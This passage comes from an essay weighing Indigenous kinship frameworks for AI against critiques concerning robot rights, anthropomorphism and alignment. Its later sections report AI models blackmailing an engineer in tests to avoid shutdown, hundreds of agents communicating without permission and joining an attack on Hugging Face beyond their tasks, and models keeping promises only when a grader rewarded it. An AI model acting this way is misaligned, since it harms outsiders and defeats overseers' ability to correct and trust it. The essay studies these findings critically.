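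Ubuntu and kinship differ more sharply over whether to save Klara or Josie when only one can be saved. Jecker and colleagues would save Josie, other things being equal, even if an improved Klara could relate to people better than any human can, because they openly judge from a human standpoint. Lewis and colleagues open their essay by denying that "man" is the height or centre of creation, so their complaint about Ito's human-centred outlook would also apply to this version of ubuntu. However, they give no rule for choosing between Klara and Josie.

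### Relationships without rights

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) also start from relationships, but they argue forcefully against robot rights. They hold that human beings live through their bodies and within social practices, and that technology is part of how they do so. A blind person's cane, for example, extends the body. The person and the cane are closely tied, but the relationship is not symmetrical. In their view, a robot relates to people as the cane does. They conclude that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. People may have good reason to look after an object, but in doing so they honour whoever made it or gave it to them.

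Barrow replies on behalf of the relational view with the example of a military robot called Boomer. Soldiers gave it a funeral and two medals because of what they had been through with it. They would not have done the same for another robot of the same model, even though it had the same makers.

Birhane and van Dijk also reject the idea of robots as slaves. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers believed they were giving painful shocks to a person who was in fact an actor. The actor came to no harm, but some volunteers were traumatised. Likewise, Birhane and van Dijk argue, treating a robot as a slave does the robot no injustice but may damage the person who does it, and perhaps society. In the kinship essay, Lewis and colleagues say much the same about masters.

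Birhane and van Dijk disagree with the essayists about comparing AI with oppressed people. They object when philosophers list robots alongside slaves and women, because they think this demeans the people listed. They also dislike the tone of writers who say that "we" emancipated slaves and women and might do the same for robots. The second objection does not apply to the essayists, who write as members of peoples whom others declared non-human. The first applies a little more, because although the essayists do not regard non-humans as inferior and so demean nobody in their own terms, a reader who ranks humans above non-humans may still find the comparison insulting.

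Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale later made the legal argument against robot rights in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024). They say the closest parallel is corporate rights, which they blame for weakening the rights of workers, consumers and voters. They call robot rights a "smoke screen" that could protect the AI industry from legal accountability. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) supports this concern by pointing to company law, where the abuse of limited liability is already a problem. Similar protection for AI would make that problem worse.

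This argument mostly does not apply to the 2018 essay, which asks for respect and reciprocity and does not propose legal rights. A duty not to abuse a chatbot gives its manufacturer no defence in court. The essayists are also wary of corporate power. Pechawis fears very intelligent systems that work for governments and corporations and are even less accountable to the public than their creators. One of his dinner guests opposed making AI kin because AI was already an "exploitative, capitalist technology".

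But respect can lead to legal rights. A guideline in the 2020 position paper mentions the rights of AI entities, and OpenGlobalRights' *Flawed case against more than human rights* lists Indigenous perspectives among the reasons that some legal systems now recognise rights for non-humans. If lawmakers extended such rights to AI, the objection would apply in full. Unlike most rivers, a chatbot has an owner who would profit from its becoming a legal person.

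The claim about what machines are does challenge the essay, Kite's section most directly. She and Birhane start from incompatible worldviews, and neither gives an argument that would persuade someone who holds the other. Arista's section is less vulnerable because people can treat AI as ʻĀIna and judge the results by pono while believing that the machine, like the cane, is not a being.

*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) warns that even some relational approaches may unintentionally divert ethical concern from the people AI already harms. This criticism fits the kinship essay poorly, since all three of its middle sections deal with exploitation or the misuse of power. But readers could easily remember the phrase about kin and forget those sections.

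### Who decides, and what should they do?

Barrow does not discuss the kinship essay, but two of his objections to Gunkel apply to any relational view. One concerns Gunkel's complaint that the properties view makes humans "judge and jury" over everyone else. Barrow points out that humans keep this role under Gunkel's view, because a human decides in each case whether the relationship is good enough.

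His other objection is that relational views give poor guidance. If moral status comes from relationships, the soldiers owe Boomer respect, while a stranger who sees it as one of many identical machines owes it nothing. The relational view gives no way to decide which of them is right. Gunkel answers with pluralism, in which people share some norms but interpret them differently. Barrow replies that pluralists need shared basic values, and that Gunkel refuses to set any in advance. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have since stressed that moral status becomes a social fact once a community has established it, so individuals cannot change it at will. This would settle the matter within Boomer's unit, but it would not resolve a dispute with outsiders or help when a whole community is mistaken.

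Kinship partly avoids the first objection, at least in Kite's version. If spirits come from elsewhere, humans recognise other beings rather than confer status on them. This argument depends on a belief that many readers will not share. Pechawis's sceptical dinner guests, by contrast, look much more like Barrow's judge and jury.

Kinship gives good guidance within a community but poor guidance between communities. Members can learn from protocol what to call a relative, what to give and when to keep quiet. Protocol is much less useful to a regulator in Brussels, who needs general rules.

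*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) tries to supply such rules. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by the depth of the relationship they produce, from a calculator to a companion app. Most of the duties fall on companies. A system that adapts to its user would have to disclose this, and the maker of a companion would have to support users through any change to its personality. The paper's main example is Replika, a companion app whose maker removed its romantic features without warning in February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority. The share of posts about mental health on the app's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%.

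Pasandi and Pasandi also use Klara to argue that moral concern does not need proof of an inner life, since readers come to care about her although Ishiguro never reveals whether she is conscious. Readers do care about her, but people also grieve for characters in novels, who do not exist, so a reader's grief is weak evidence that anyone owes Klara anything.

Pasandi and Pasandi's tiers give the guidance that Barrow found missing. They also place obligations on companies, which Birhane and her colleagues feared would be shielded from responsibility. But almost every rule protects the user, and hardly any address what the machine itself might be owed. Even the top tier, "precautionary moral consideration", requires measures such as clinical oversight and safeguards for vulnerable people.

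The framework draws on posthumanist and feminist theory, research on embodied cognition, and fiction. One of its principles, which is close to Kite's, is that nobody can sensibly extend moral consideration to an AI system while ignoring the mines, water and energy that sustain it. Kite would go further, because in her account the stones are ancestors and have a claim of their own.

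## Does calling AI kin mislead people or leave alignment unsolved?

Critics can object that kinship language encourages people to see a mind, a friend or an elder in a commercial product, and that respecting a machine does not make it safe. Pechawis reported some of these doubts in the 2018 essay, alongside his own case for accepting AI as kin.

### Doubts inside the essay

Most of Pechawis's dinner guests, who came from several Indigenous nations, opposed making AI kin. He had not expected this, and the vehemence of some guests surprised him even more. One guest was wary of the idea because people had already advanced AI as an exploitative technology, and wrote in an email that continuing on that route did not bode well for AI. The guest objected to how people make and use AI, and took no view on whether it has a mind. A family that adopted such a product as a relative would also let the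 company behind it into the family.

Keith Goulet, the Cree language keeper who readily worked out how to address an AI, was more cautious when Pechawis asked whether he would accept one as kin. After some thought he said "yes, but with a proviso", and gave his example of the giraffe and the grandchild. He also suggested that many Cree people would flatly refuse, and Pechawis agreed.

Pechawis concluded from this that acceptance depends partly on how human, or perhaps how natural, the newcomer seems. That is awkward for the kinship approach, because if seeming human helps a machine gain acceptance, a company can improve its product's chances by giving it a pleasant voice and a name.

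Pechawis ends by calling the machines kin and asking people to imagine the relationship with love instead of fear. But he sets his section partly in a speculative future where conscious machines mix with humans through avatars. His argument for welcoming those machines does not automatically apply to a subscription chatbot.

### Who would an AI Elder answer to?

In *Relational Futures* (2026), Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell of Macquarie University in Australia put a version of the idea to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The study drew on an online survey with 36 respondents and on yarning circles, a form of group conversation, with 22 participants. Carlson and Worrell used AI to create a picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example to people reconnecting with their culture. They also invited participants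 to imagine AI built around care and responsibility to community instead of speed.

*No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) describes a blunt reaction. Participants wanted to know who the Elder would speak for, who it would answer to, and how it could have any real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell explain that Elders do more than hold knowledge. People trust them because of their relationships, their responsibilities, and their accountability over time. The researchers conclude that AI cannot be in relationship "in that way". It "can't carry obligation", nobody can hold it accountable, and it cannot have a connection to community or to Country, the Aboriginal term for land and the life and law that belong to it.

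If Carlson and Worrell are right, only humans have duties in the relationship, which challenges the kinship approach's idea of "duties on both sides." Arista's 2018 section would lose little, since almost all the duties she described were human ones, but "reciprocity" would be too strong a word for what a machine can do.

But the study is weak evidence against the essay. The sample was small and entirely Australian, the findings are preliminary, and the researchers were not testing the essay's proposal. They also asked about the role of Elder, which is especially demanding because it carries authority. Goulet imagined a younger brother or sister, and the Anishinaabe participants in the 2019 workshops suggested a ceremonial helper. Someone who rejects a machine as an Elder might accept it as a helper. But Brown's virtual eel is an elder that decides when a lesson may end, so the same questions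 about who it answers to would apply.

The participants objected to "false relationality", in which a system imitates a relationship without the responsibility that normally comes with it, not to technology in general. According to elliottbledsoe.wtf's *Been briefed* (2026), a summary of the study, they used AI a lot but had mixed confidence in it, and they saw potential for reviving languages and improving access to services. One participant's biggest concern was that Indigenous people would be left behind. *Relational Futures* recommends clear limits on AI in care and relational settings, with human accountability at the centre.

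The same study describes data centres as "deeply entangled with Country" because of the land and resources they use. This is close to Kite's argument that a relationship with AI is also a relationship with mines and stones. Both accounts connect machines to the land, but Carlson and Worrell argue that a machine cannot be accountable for what it takes from the land. People can accept a duty to the land on these grounds without calling the machine a relative.

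### Must kin seem human?

Kiki King objects to humanising language of any kind. In *AI is Anti-Indigenous, Emerging as the New Colonial Force*, written for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, King (2026) argues that companies use terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" to make their products seem human and win unearned trust. King also says that AI is neither intelligent nor learning, which is hard to defend in 2026. But the argument about trust doesn't depend on that claim, because even a very capable system can mislead people about whose interests it serves. If "machine learning" misleads customers, calling AI a "younger brother" could mislead them more.

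Psychological evidence supports this worry. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) review research on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, and report that it is largely involuntary. In experiments from the 1990s, people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them despite knowing they were machines. Lonely people seem especially susceptible. Participants saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human when researchers made them more aware of their loneliness. Users who trust a conversational system or grow attached to it may reveal too much, come to depend on it, or become easier to manipulate.

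A good reply is that the essayists' idea of kinship does not depend on human likeness. Hawaiians honour kalo as an elder brother although it looks nothing like one. Kite's grandfather calls the stones in his hand ancestors. Lewis and colleagues begin their conclusion with a line from *Mr. Gizmo*, a story by the Ojibway writer Drew Hayden Taylor, in which the speaker claims to have always been conscious, just like the listener's bed and bike.

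Kite could also challenge the term "anthropomorphism". Akbulut and colleagues include the dancing stars of Indigenous American creation stories among their examples of it. But if rocks and weather have an interior life, as she says they do in Lakota thought, then an interior life is not a specifically human trait, and recognising one in a rock does not mean treating the rock as human. Calling this an error therefore assumes a view of the world that she rejects.

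This reply does not address the harm, though. A stone gives its owner no false signals, but a chatbot answers in fluent sentences, which Akbulut and colleagues count as a human-like cue in themselves, so someone who shares Kite's view of stones could still be fooled by a companion app.

The essay's wording also weakens the reply. Lewis and colleagues raise the question of kinship because people are making machines with "increasing levels of sentient-like behaviour", so they give resemblance to a living mind as a reason to consider AI kin. In their conclusion, they warn against treating "the human-like" as slaves. Lewis still used this language two years later, when he asked in Davidson's article for CIFAR whether AI is "a slave to a human master".

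Following Deloria, Kite uses "slavery" broadly enough to include even objects that people control by force. But most readers will assume a slave is someone. If they read about slaves and sentient-like machines before they reach the discussion of stones, they will probably picture a captive mind.

ʻĀIna is less likely to mislead, because few people expect land to console them or remember details about them. It would support a design that encourages restraint and care without giving the machine a personality. Arista later suggested giving it a "chatty personality" for language practice, but learners may feel least ashamed of their mistakes when they remember that nobody is listening.

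Companies would also find kinship language useful, much as Birhane and her colleagues feared they would find robot rights useful. A community can guard against this by deciding for itself what to call a system and refusing the name its maker supplies. The essay's emphasis on protocol, unlike a slogan about "making kin," supports such a refusal.

### Respect does not make a system obey

Even if everyone treated AI with respect and nobody mistook it for a person, an AI system might still deceive its users or damage other people's computers. Alignment requires developers to choose a system's values and then get the system to act on them, and kinship has much more to offer on the first task than on the second.

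Suvradip Maitra made an early case in 2020 for using Indigenous thought to supplement alignment. Maitra argued that aligning AI with human values would fall short as people gave up more control, especially to machines with general intelligence, and that people would also need to change their attitude and treat AI as part of their network of relationships. In Maitra's view, Lakota ritual could make people more comfortable with the idea of a non-human that has a soul, and Hawaiian stories could supply models for living with one. Maitra, who cited the kinship essay, saw this as a step toward a symbiotic relationship between people and AI.

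Symbiosis depends on how both parties behave, however, and Maitra's proposal mainly changes how humans behave. It might affect machines indirectly, since people who expect to live with a system may build it more carefully. But an owner's respect for a system does not guarantee that the system will treat the owner well.

Maitra's wider complaint about alignment has gained support. Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that a company repeats a colonial practice when it treats its own Western ethics as universally correct and trains a model accordingly. *Culture in the Code* (2026) observes that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with "Western" values. These are good reasons to involve more people in choosing a model's values, but a model that learned Cree values and ignored them would be no safer than one that ignored Western values.

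Pechawis feared AI systems that would faithfully serve governments and corporations. "I am not worried about rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet to destroy humanity," he wrote, referring to the computer network in the *Terminator* films. This view is his alone, and Arista's section does not discuss rogue AI.

By 2026 this contrast was harder to maintain. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated without permission during a test in July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, so Pechawis was right to worry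 about accountability. But the agents were not faithfully serving the company, so the danger came from both the institution and the machines.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what METR calls the "collective". Cooperation within the group helped it harm outsiders, even though people would call such risk-taking generous in a human family. Reciprocity among members makes a group safe for outsiders only if the members also accept duties to those outsiders.

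### Can stories teach a machine to behave?

Pechawis did suggest ways to influence the machines themselves. He doubted that AI built in Indigenous programming languages would be enough, because Indigenous people, who are about 5% of Canada's population and 2% of the United States', could make only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. He therefore hoped that a self-aware AI might learn Indigenous languages and, through them, the cultures. Some communities might even invite it to sacred ceremonies.

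In 2018 this was speculation, but later experiments make part of it more plausible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They suspected that the models were falling back on expectations learned from science fiction. They trained a model on new stories about AIs that behaved well, along with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

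Including reasons in the training examples also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples in which an assistant only resisted temptation, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a dataset of temptations 28 times as large.

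This is encouraging for people who believe stories carry ethics. Arista called moʻolelo an "operating code" for people, and stories evidently influence language models too. But the stories in the experiment came from a language model that followed a company's constitution. No community had passed them down through generations, and nobody was responsible for telling them correctly.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a reason for caution. It tested whether models do what developers want or what they believe will earn a high score. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on false documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's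 leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version kept or broke its promises largely according to what it believed the grader wanted. That is a serious problem for the covenants that Deloria described and the essayists want, because a covenant is worth little if one party keeps it only for a reward. The model resembles the tourist in Michael Running Wolf's story, who learned his manners under threat of a fine. If a community trained an AI on its protocol and scored the results, the AI could become good at impressing the scorers.

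The two sets of findings are compatible. Højmark and colleagues studied model versions without safety training, so they did not show that the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* fail. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further training, but measured them mostly in artificial tests, where a model that had learned to produce what graders like might also do well. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, acknowledges that fully aligning highly intelligent models is still unsolved. Neither team tested kinship, so their results don't show whether Hawaiian or Cree stories would work better than a company's constitution, or whether calling a model a relative would change anything.

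A direct test would also be hard to run properly, because researchers would need to put a community's stories into the training data, and the company that owned the model could then profit from them. Arista's account of kapu is a warning against this kind of careless copying, and Carlson and Worrell want to keep cultural knowledge out of AI systems unless its holders have authorised its use. The people best placed to test whether their stories improve a machine may therefore have good reasons to withhold them.

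### Kin with limits

Defenders of the kinship approach can reply that kinship was never the same as trust. Goulet attached a proviso, and Pechawis would make any invitation to a ceremony depend on the particular AI and the people hosting. In Kite's section, Severt Young Bear says the Lakota ceremony for making relatives has "a right and wrong way". The 2018 essay does not use the word kapu, but Arista discusses kapu in her later writing on archives, and its restrictions on who may know something could easily extend to what a machine may see or do.

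A community could accept an AI as a relative and still deny it access to a sacred chant, a bank account or the internet. Most families set similar limits for small children. Respect might even require such limits if they protect other kin.

This answers the charge of naivety well, but it leaves enforcement to engineers. OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents apart, and many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds but joined it anyway. Protocol can establish which limits are legitimate and who may change them. People follow it partly because they care about their standing with relatives, and there is little reason to assume that a language model does. Engineers therefore also have to build limits that hold when a machine ignores protocol.

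The hardest practical question is whether the kinship approach can work beyond one community. Lewis and colleagues admit that they do not know, and they expect it to take a long time to turn their concepts into hardware requirements and software specifications. The difficulty comes partly from the approach itself. They write that Indigenous ways of knowing do not treat generalisation as good in itself, and that knowledge helps people live well in a particular territory. But a commercial model serves people in many territories at once.

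Varshney suggests getting around this by letting many communities adapt a model instead of looking for one set of rules. He draws on *viśeṣa-dharma*, a Hindu idea that right and wrong depend on context. His example is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made for East Africa by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Kiswahili text and on instructions for answering questions about health and farming. Adapting a model this way is more practical than inventing a Cree programming language, and a small population could do it if a developer released its model openly.

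Local adaptation suits questions of language, manners and who may hear a story. It is less suited to preventing attacks on outsiders, who had no say in the local rules. Hugging Face was an outsider to OpenAI's test, so even a protocol that OpenAI's agents followed perfectly would have protected Hugging Face only if that protocol included duties to outsiders.
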